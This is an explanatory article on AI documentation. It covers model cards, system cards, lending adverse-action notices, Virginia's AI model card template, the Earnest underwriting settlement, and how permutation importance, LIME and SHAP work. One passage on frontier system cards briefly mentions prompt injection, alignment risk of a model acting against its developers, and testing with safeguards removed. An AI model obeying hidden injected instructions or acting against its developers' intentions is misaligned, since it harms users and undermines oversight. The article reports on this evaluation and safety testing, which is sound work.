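# Model cards, decision rationales and user disclosures: what they say about an AI system and how far to rely on them

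## What explanation artifacts are, who writes them and who reads them

An explanation artifact is a standardized document or message that describes what an AI system is or how it behaves, or explains why it produced an output. Technology companies publish them with new models, lenders send them to rejected applicants, and public agencies file them before using a system. They range from a single line of text to dozens of pages.

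The *AI Model Card* of Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, headed "AI Explainability Template", combines several kinds of explanation artifact in one form. State agencies complete it and attach it to a system's entry in the state's AI registry. The first part covers the system's owner, its intended use and the people it affects. The second covers training data, accuracy, fairness tests and known limitations. The third has one box for "Feature Importance Scores", which describe the model in general, and another for "Feature Contribution Scores", which explain one person's result. The change log that follows records who created and approved the document.

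Most of these parts also exist as separate documents. A model card is a structured document that describes one model's intended use, training, test results and limits. A feature importance summary lists inputs ("features") with a score for how much each affected the model's outputs. Scores for one person can be used to fill in a decision rationale template, a fixed form for stating the reasons for a decision about that person. In US lending, the completed form is the adverse action notice, which a lender must send after refusing credit or worsening its terms. The reasons in the notice often come from a list of reason codes, standard phrases such as "too many recent credit enquiries" that each correspond to an input of the scoring model.

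The form has no text for the public. The state's IT agency, VITA, sets that text separately in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026). A user-facing disclosure is a notice or label telling people that AI is in use, what it does and what rights they have. Virginia's shortest version reads "This decision or output was generated by artificial intelligence." The same policy bars AI from any decision or approval process if nobody can explain its decision logic. An agency that cannot fill in the third part of the form for a decision-making system may therefore be barred from using it.

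### Writers and readers

The office's *AI Model Card Guidebook & Template* gives the job to two people: a senior executive who is accountable for the system, and a "data steward", often from the IT staff, who maintains the paperwork. It allows two to four hours for a low-risk system and eight to twelve for anything riskier. Neither person needs to have built the model. If a vendor built it, the agency should get the technical answers from the vendor, and the guidebook treats failure to supply them as a red flag.

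The vendor here is the developer, which builds the model, and the agency is the deployer, which uses it on or for people. In lending, a scoring company may develop a credit score that a bank deploys. The bank owes a refused applicant an explanation, but the scoring company knows how the score works. Much of the information in what a deployer signs therefore comes from the developer, and the office's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* tells agencies to run their own tests on Virginia data before they believe it.

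An engineer reads explanation artifacts to find out whether a model will work in a new product, a buyer to compare it with a rival, a regulator to find evidence of compliance, and a person subject to a decision to learn what happened and what to do next. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards to serve all of these readers at once, including affected individuals who might use a card to pursue remedies.

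In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 papers with evidence on how they work in practice. They concluded that no single form of documentation serves every group equally well. For example, the technical reports on the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 dense pages, which suits researchers and few others. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes researchers at Berkeley who complained that long model cards and system cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

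In Virginia, the person a decision is about gets the one-line disclaimer. If a system makes decisions about citizens, that person also gets an explanation of how the agency uses AI, how far humans check it and how to appeal. VITA's policy does not list individual contribution scores among the required disclosures, although the bias guidebook says the scores can be used in appeals.

### Model and system, global and local

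Readers also differ in whether they want a description of the model, the whole system or the company, as Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) observe in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. A model turns inputs into an output, such as an applicant's probability of default. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the cut-off score, the fixed rules, any other models and the staff who can overrule them.

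A lending case shows how much a decision can depend on rules outside the model. Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to end an investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General. The law firm DLA Piper reported in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) that the settlement became public on July 10, 2025. Earnest denied the allegations, which the Attorney General's Office set out in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Applications passed through three stages, and the first two included "knockout rules" that declined anyone who missed a threshold. Until June 2023, one such rule automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card. Even a flawless card for the model behind the final risk score would have omitted this rule, because it declined applicants before they were scored.

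A system card, a longer document on a released AI product, covers the model together with its safeguards and safety tests. There is disagreement over whether standards should extend that far. The US standards institute NIST left system-level documentation out of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) because it would bring in many further considerations, such as architecture and the interactions between models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from those interactions, according to CADE's report *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The green-card rule lends some support to the group's position.

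The two score boxes on Virginia's form mark a different division. A global explanation is an account of a model's behaviour overall, and a local explanation is an account of one output. Virginia's guidebook illustrates both with an invented system that picks out applications for food benefits that are likely to succeed. Globally, household income relative to the poverty level carries 35% of the weight, the number of dependents 20% and employment status 15%, with housing, age and "other factors" making up the rest. The local explanation concerns one applicant whom the model scored at 0.98. Low income added 0.42, three school-aged children 0.28 and unemployment 0.18, while $8,500 in liquid assets took away 0.09. (The example uses SHAP, a method built on Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.)

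The assets are the only listed item that counted against this applicant, and the global list does not include them. Similarly, a bank can truthfully tell its regulator that payment history dominates its lending model and still refuse someone with a perfect payment history who opened four new accounts last month.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can have the right scope and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers had often conflated the two. A program trained to write explanations from human-written examples will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a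 plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

The allegations against Earnest include a similar problem in lending. Employees who declined an applicant by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some educational variables, although the company's models used variables such as school rank, degree type and the default rate at the applicant's school. The Attorney General's Office alleges that when the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. The applicant's denial letter would then have given an ordinary credit reason, and the applicant could not have told that it was the wrong one.

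Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people consult an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct.

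Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly, but the results depend on the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something, so they proposed asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which kinds of input.

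### Four kinds of statement

Faithfulness applies to only some of what these documents contain. A completed Virginia form mixes records, measurements, causal claims and commitments, often in neighbouring boxes, and each kind has to be checked differently.

A record states what somebody did. In the guidebook's example, the entry "450,000 applications" from 2019 to 2024 is true if the developer trained the model on those applications, and the evidence is in the developer's files. Winecoff and Bogen note that facts about process, such as how people labelled the data or which reviews took place, cannot be worked out from the finished components, and that staff who reconstruct them later make mistakes.

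The 91.5% accuracy in the same example is a measurement of one version of the model, on one set of test cases, at one cut-off, and anybody who has all three can repeat it. A correct measurement can still mislead, as this one does if readers don't know that accuracy falls to 72% for applications with missing income documents. This is why Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, did not want suppliers to choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they may choose ones that make the product look good.

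"Low income added 0.42" and "we refused you because of too many recent enquiries" are both causal claims. Each is true if the input had the stated effect, so the natural test is to remove or change that input, run the model again and see whether the output changes as stated. A claim that passes this test may still explain only the model's output and not the decision. Until 2018, according to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest's underwriters had discretion in practice to override the model on both approval and price. If an underwriter overrode the model to refuse an applicant, even a perfect explanation of the score would not have given the reason for the refusal.

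Undertakings are commitments about future conduct. In the guidebook's example, the agency commits to issuing an alert within 15 minutes of a fault, starting a root-cause analysis within 24 hours, and never using the system to deny an application automatically. Checking whether the agency kept these commitments requires a log or an audit, because no test of the model can confirm it. Under Earnest's policy, the compliance officer was supposed to receive certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. The Attorney General's Office alleges that the officer never received any.

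### From credit notices to model cards

The credit notice is by far the oldest of these documents. The U.S. Congress passed the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, and the provisions on refusals took effect a year later. They entitle an applicant who suffers adverse action to a statement of reasons, which must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". That wording remains in the U.S. Code (2020). The same Act already addressed statistical scoring by setting conditions for any "empirically derived credit system" that considers age.

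Documents about the models themselves came four decades later, from engineers. In March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, modeled on the sheets that come with every electronic component and list its operating characteristics and test results. In August, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets for whole AI services, which may chain several models together (speech recognition, then translation, then speech synthesis). They modeled these on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer tests its own product and vouches for it in writing. In October, Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the model card, a one- or two-page document with test results broken down by groups such as age and sex.

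All three were voluntary and written mainly for other professionals, whereas the law requires the credit notice, which tells one person about one decision. Virginia's form combines the two traditions. Standards are still being developed. NIST issued an initial public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, by Amironesei and Dunietz, in July 2026.

### Wrong at the start, or out of date

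Any of these documents can be wrong from the day someone signs it. If the allegations are right, Earnest's drop-down menu routinely produced such errors. Haste can also cause them, and Winecoff and Bogen cite studies in which staff pasted in text about a different system or left questions blank. Mitchell and colleagues conceded from the outset that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

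A document that was accurate when written can also become outdated because the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for either would misdescribe the other. According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest's refinancing model used the default rate at an applicant's school until September 13, 2017, so a correct list of its inputs would have become outdated when that use ended.

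Virginia's form calls for a review every quarter or on any material change, while the state's guidebook sets a minimum of once a year, or whenever the agency retrains the model or its use changes. In November 2025 the state legislature's review commission found that some agencies were leaving uses of AI out of the registry that holds these forms, and that nobody was regularly updating the status of the cases already entered (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*, 2025).

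## What model cards and system cards contain

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card and included two completed examples. One documents a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Although the classifier is simple, its card shows what each section is for, and later formats are easiest to describe by how much of that card's structure they kept.

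### The nine sections

The Model Details section gives the model's developer, date, version, type and licence, and an address for questions. In the example, researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built version 1 in 2018, starting from a network already trained to recognise faces. The Intended Use section lists the uses the developer had in mind and those it advises against. The smile detector is for drawing cartoon smiles on photos, finding pictures of people smiling in an album or giving details to blind people, and is intended particularly for younger audiences. It is not for detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the photos went by physical appearance rather than feelings.

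Factors are the conditions that might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the light. In this section, the developer is supposed to list the factors that probably matter separately from the factors it tested, and explain any difference. The card names age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but the developers tested only age and gender, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest.

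The Metrics section lists the error rates and the cut-off score at which the developer measured them. The Evaluation Data and Training Data sections describe the datasets, in this case two parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Mitchell and colleagues wanted as much detail about training data as about test data, but accepted that some developers could not give it. Their other example, the card for the toxicity classifier, describes its training data only as proprietary and including comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with labels from crowd workers.

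"Quantitative Analyses" gives the results for each factor alone and for factors in combination. The last two sections are "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations". The smile detector's ethics section contains little more than a note that the faces belong to public figures. Its caveats section is more useful because it includes a warning that the results do not cover race or skin type, which earlier researchers had found to be a source of unequal errors.

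### Why the results are split by group

A smile detector can miss a smile or report one that isn't there. The card gives four error rates because each kind of mistake can be measured as a share of two totals. The false negative rate is the share of smiling people whom the detector misses, and the false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong. The other two are the share of unsmiling people whom it labels as smiling and the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong. At the chosen cut-off, all four rates lie between 4% and 14%, which seems acceptable for an app that decorates photographs.

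Splitting the results by sex and age revealed two problems. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so more of the smiles it detected on them were false. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems, and a table split only by sex would have understated the second by averaging older men with younger ones.

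Mitchell and colleagues ask for results for combined groups as well as single ones. They take their argument from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges observed that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Counting hires by sex alone or by race alone therefore hid the fact that a Black woman had no chance of a job.

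Readers need the rest of the card to interpret the figures. Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and mistakes 5% of unsmiling faces for smiling ones. Given 1,000 photographs, half of them of smiling people, it produces 450 correct "smiling" verdicts and 25 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of about 5%. If only 200 of the 1,000 people are smiling, the same detector produces 180 correct verdicts and 40 wrong ones, a rate of about 18%. If older male celebrities smile less for the camera, this might account for part of their bad result. Anyone who wants to use the detector on other photographs has to know what was in the test set before relying on the figure.

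Different people care most about different errors. If a lending model predicts which applicants will repay, a false negative is a reliable applicant whom the lender turns away, and a false discovery is an approved borrower who defaults. Applicants have reason to worry about false negatives, and the lender's finance department about false discoveries. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where those running the system want few misses and the people being watched want few false alarms. They recommend listing all the error rates and stating which ones the developer prioritized. The choice also matters for judging fairness, because equal false negative rates across groups satisfy one standard definition of it ("equality of opportunity"), and a model can satisfy that definition while failing another.

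### Headers, fields and free text

Most model cards today are pages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download. Such platforms hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's format as having two parts. A short header holds labelled metadata in YAML, a plain-text notation, so that software can search and sort it. Below the header is ordinary text with headings, written in Markdown, which a person has to read. The standard template has headings for bias, risks and limitations, but they are optional.

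The US standards institute's July 2026 draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, gives the whole document more structure, with eight top-level "root fields" for a model. The right-hand column of the table below roughly matches these fields to the sections of the 2018 proposal.

| Root field in the draft | Status | Nearest section in Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying Descriptors | Required | Model Details |
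| Intended Use | Optional | Intended Use |
| Usage Rights and Restrictions | Optional | Model Details (licence) |
| Design | Optional | Model Details (model type) |
| Training | Optional | Training Data |
| Evaluation | Optional | Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Quantitative Analyses |
| Maintenance and Monitoring | Optional | None |
| Governance | Recommended | Ethical Considerations, in part |

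Only the identifying field is compulsory, so a document that pinned down which model it was about and stopped there would conform. The four sections on testing, which were the heart of the original card, have shrunk to one optional field, and its description mentions evidence of quality and risk but not results by group. (The standard would be voluntary in any case. "Required" means only that a developer who leaves the field out can't claim to follow it.)

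Amironesei and Dunietz kept the core this loose to fit any organisation and any kind of model, and they expect "profiles" to tighten it. A profile is an add-on that anyone can write for a particular field, country or level of risk. It can make optional fields compulsory or add new ones, but it can't relax the template. The draft's own default profile raises Intended Use, Design, Training and Evaluation to "recommended". It also requires a short description of the model, a version number for the document and, if outsiders can use the model under conditions, licence terms. An entry on efforts to make the model's outputs understandable remains optional. How much a card under this standard would contain therefore depends mostly on which profile a buyer or regulator requires.

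The draft also defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters. This definition excludes filters that check a language model's output, even when they come with the model. The drafters could not find a principled way to include some of these components without documenting entire systems, and asked reviewers for suggestions.

### What a system card adds

For a frontier language model, that boundary excludes much of what a customer encounters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model released in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed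 in November. A model card in the draft standard's sense would be the same for both products, although Mythos will do some tasks that Fable's safeguards block.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the November card by chapter number. The card begins with a summary of the model's training. Chapter 2 reports tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The chapter covers biological threats, a report by the outside evaluator METR, and an update on alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. Separate chapters cover cybersecurity and how the model and its safeguards handle harmful requests. Chapter 5 covers "agentic safety", the model's conduct when it operates software on its own. Its topics include influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an attacker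 hides instructions in material that the model will read. The card also assesses the model's own welfare.

Several of these chapters end in a judgement, which the older format had no section for. In September the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. These judgements are based on measurements, but another laboratory could repeat every test and still reach different ones.

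Readers also need to check which version of the system each result describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, includes agentic safety tests that the company ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. For the test of covert influence operations, the company used another variant, with reduced safety training. Both choices are sensible for finding out how bad things could get when the safeguards fail, but the results are a poor guide to what a customer would see. Many of the summary's results are also relative ("broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5"), so readers need an earlier card to know how good they are.

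OpenAI's documents also cover safeguards. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks all text and images going into the generator and another check on the finished picture, either of which can block the result.

Laboratories differ more on subjects where no common practice has formed. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) examines what documents from 2024 and 2025 report about bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 report mentions a test on BBQ, a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. The French company Mistral reported results on BBQ and one other dataset for its Mixtral model. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro emphasizes safety and review processes, and the report on DeepSeek's third model has little or nothing about bias. Even the documents that include numbers are hard to compare because they do not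 describe the tests fully enough.

Splitting results by group, which worked well for detecting smiles, is also harder for a model that writes text. Vladimirova and colleagues show this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They asked it to write about people who differed by sex and religion (Christian or Muslim) in four occupations, varying the wording, the settings and the random seed. The four kinds of task included a job applicant's description, a story to continue and a personnel memo. They then counted stereotyped words and assumed that an auditor would object at a rate of 5%. Every group exceeded 5% in the stories and none did in the memos, so an auditor who used only one kind of task could honestly have reported either result.

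Vladimirova and colleagues therefore propose a "Fairness Card", on which the developer would record the prompts, the settings, the number of samples, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals. Refusing one group's requests more often than another's is itself unfair, yet many auditors discard refusals as missing data. One small model cannot show how common such reversals are, and they state that large studies with stable results would make their proposal less urgent. Until such studies exist, a bias score in a system card means little without the prompts used to produce it.

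### A card with usable error figures

Laboratories still publish the older kind of card for models with a single job. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a model card for a classifier that flags possible child sexual abuse material in images. Like the cards proposed in 2018, it covers architecture, data, training, test results, performance by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations. It also includes sections on how the company chose the version it launched and how to fit the classifier into a larger child-safety system.

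A deployer can use these figures. OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). For every 100 images the old tool flags, the new one would flag 52 and find about as many abusive images, so each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be right. This would nearly halve the distressing work of staff who have to look at every flagged image.

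*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. The signal therefore missed nearly 39% of the first group and about 10% to 16% of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected as abuse of children in the other groups. An organisation that knows this, and not just the average, has reason to lower its cut-off score, send more images to human reviewers or press OpenAI for a better version.

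The early partners' results need more careful reading because they measure different things and can't be compared directly. One company's reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban. A third found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The 72% is the share of high-confidence flags that were right. The 90% measures how many of the abusive cases the classifier found. The one in four depends on the company's rules for banning people as much as on the classifier.

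Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on the 2018 proposal, could not establish whether rival classifiers do better or worse, because the other developers publish no cards. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to investigate the causes. They say one obstacle to such openness is companies' fear of criticism and even liability. Because only OpenAI published its figures, it is the only company with a bad result on record.

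### What the law prescribes

The law requires few of these contents. Chae and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU or 10<sup>26</sup> in California. These thresholds exclude nearly all the models on a site like Hugging Face.

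The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to inform the businesses that build on their models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's properties, distribution and licences, intended uses, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Each item is marked for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses. The authorities receive their items only on request, and the code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require it. The form can therefore contain more about training and energy than a public card, but the people affected by the model may never see any of it.

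A US federal rule on health-record software, finalised in December 2023, came closer to making model cards compulsory. It listed 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. Clinics that use such a tool from a certified software company must be able to look up its intended use, the uses its developer warns against, its inputs, how the developer checked for fairness, whether anyone validated it on outside data, how well it performed and when it will next be updated. Much of this overlaps with Mitchell and colleagues' list, which did not include a maintenance schedule. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules.

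### How fully developers fill them in

Where model cards are voluntary, nearly all developers now publish something by that name. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, 85% had an explicit licence, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model.

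Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in each model card and found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Users evidently do not avoid badly documented models enough to affect the figures, so a developer loses little by leaving sections thin.

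A keyword count is a crude measure of depth, and it probably makes the cards look more thorough than they are. A warning that the model "may generate harmful content" contains the right keywords but includes no test, no observed failure and no indication of when the safeguards fail. Chae and colleagues criticize such sentences, and they also found a gap that the 2018 format was not designed to cover. Many models learn from text that other models wrote, or from another model's ratings of their answers, and the cards rarely disclose this consistently. Somebody who builds on such a model therefore cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from. The "safety card" that Chae and colleagues propose would start by disclosing which other models contributed to the training.

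Developers have neglected much the same sections for years. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 32,000 Hugging Face cards. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often skipped environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Yang and colleagues later reviewed 240 popular projects on three platforms and listed 217 separate items of documentation. They found that developers over-reported performance, under-reported risks, maintenance and accountability, and scattered the information across project descriptions, model cards and lists of reported bugs.

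Yang and colleagues offer a scoring scheme to show developers how much documentation is enough. They weight each item by how often it appears in the 240 projects. This seems to copy existing practice where a norm should guide it, because an item that almost everyone omits will count for little, however much a reader may need it.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) avoided that problem by starting from what cards ought to contain. It drew 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and documentation frameworks and looked for them in ten cards. Five came from a pool that earlier researchers had praised, and five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of their data, training or results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. Security and privacy measures,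 which the guidelines stress, rarely appeared in either set, and explainability, user autonomy and fairness were also poorly covered. The sample is too small to support percentages. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that the original model card format is partly responsible for the gaps, since it left ethics as a vague heading at the end of the document.

The large companies do not do much better as a group. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models. IBM's score is strong evidence that a commercial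 developer can be open, although IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than other companies.

### The case for leaving things out

Outside readers ask for something slightly different from completeness. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society between July and October 2023 and asked for their reactions to real cards and similar documents from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States. All three interviewers were Microsoft employees at the time, and some people refused to take part for that reason, so the sample may lean towards people with some sympathy for the industry.

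Many of them, however, felt that the documents treated the people affected by a model as secondary. A card for a face recognition model, for example, covers accuracy in detail but has little about how the police or an employer might use the model. "A more accurate Big Brother isn’t safer or better," one researcher said. Others suspected that companies published cards for their most presentable models and kept quiet about the ones that needed scrutiny. An attorney who read about a tool that guesses people's feelings from text thought its limitations were so serious that listing them did not justify selling it. Several also objected to instructions in the documents that users make responsible choices, because these seemed to shift the blame from the company to users.

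A fuller card would address only some of this. It could include the decisions the interviewees asked about, such as who framed the problem and what the company paid the data labellers. It could not make anyone withdraw a bad product. One interviewee also worried that seeing a harm written down might make readers care about it less. More complete cards also don't help if a company publishes none for its riskiest model.

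Amironesei and Dunietz accept several of developers' reasons for omitting information. Details of a dataset may reveal a company's plans to competitors or expose people whose information is in it. Test results that help buyers may also help attackers. Long documents are harder to read and to keep current. The draft standard therefore advises developers to leave out private and proprietary information, and expects public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators. Mitchell and colleagues had likewise said that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

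These reasons don't justify everything companies tend to leave out. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold how a training dataset was made, but a weak reason to withhold error rates by age or race, which reveal very little about how to copy the product. Publishing a working method of getting past a safeguard does risk misuse, but a developer can report how often its safeguards failed without describing the method. To aid readability, the draft itself suggests separate versions for different readers, or a structure that lets them skip what they don't need, though each extra version is more work to maintain.

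Liability is the hardest reason for not disclosing risks to address. A civil-society researcher told Kawakami and colleagues that companies' legal departments discourage them from disclosing risks, because a company that admits it knew of a harm may be easier to sue. Some interviewees wanted a protected way for companies to show unfinished or flawed models to outsiders. Without one, a lawyer's safest advice is often to keep the limitations section vague.

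## How feature importance summaries are computed and what they show

Feature importance summaries are meant to show which inputs a model's outputs depend on. The test results on a model card don't show this, only how often the model is right. Most summaries come from software that feeds altered inputs to a trained model and records how the outputs change. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all work this way but measure different things, and readers easily mistake one for another.

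### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy over many cases depends on each input. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans that the model did not see in training, and knows which borrowers defaulted. The model predicts the outcome correctly for 85% of the loans. The lender then shuffles the column for card utilisation (the share of a borrower's credit limit in use), so that each borrower gets somebody else's figure while their other data stays the same. If accuracy falls to 78%, utilisation has an importance of seven percentage points. The lender repeats the shuffle a few times and averages the results, then does the same for each of the other columns.

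Permutation importance takes little computation because nobody has to retrain the model. But the score has no direction, so it does not show whether high utilisation helps or hurts an applicant, and it does not explain any individual's result. It can also miss inputs that matter. If a model marks down applicants from one district even though they are no riskier than anyone else, shuffling the districts moves the same mistakes to other people, so accuracy stays about the same and the district gets an importance near zero.

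### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, explains a single output by fitting a simple model to similar cases. For a refused applicant, the software generates perhaps several hundred applicants who differ slightly from the real one and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting scores, giving the closest cases the most weight, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. A coefficient of −3 for credit utilisation means that, near this applicant, the score drops by about three points for each extra percentage point of utilisation.

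Someone has to choose how far "near" extends, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose the model deducts 40 points once utilisation passes 80%, and the applicant is at 90%. If the invented applicants all lie between 85% and 95%, they all get the deduction, so the coefficient for utilisation is about zero. If they range from 60% to 100%, only some get it, and the coefficient is clearly negative.

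The invented applicants are random, so two runs on the same person can also differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a model's score for one applicant and a reference score, and divides it among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the inputs as the players. If we start with a reference applicant and switch the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, each switch changes the score by an amount that may depend on which switches came before it. An input's Shapley value is the average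 change it causes over all possible orders.

In symbols, the Shapley value of input $i$ in a model with $n$ inputs is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of that group. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The square bracket is the change in output from adding $i$ to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

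Suppose an applicant has high card utilisation and a short credit history. Compared with a reference applicant who has neither, high utilisation alone lowers the score by 40 points and a short history alone by 20, but the two together lower it by 100 because the model treats the combination as especially risky. If utilisation is counted first, it accounts for 40 points and history for the remaining 60. If history is counted first, it accounts for 20 and utilisation for the remaining 80. Averaged over the two orders, utilisation accounts for 60 points and history for 40.

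The two values add up to the 100 points that the applicant lost. This property, called completeness, is much of the method's appeal because it leaves none of the difference unexplained. Readers can also use it to check how much of a score the listed inputs account for. In Virginia's invented food-benefits case, the four listed contributions add up to 0.79 and the model's score was 0.98, so the baseline and any unlisted inputs must supply the other 0.19.

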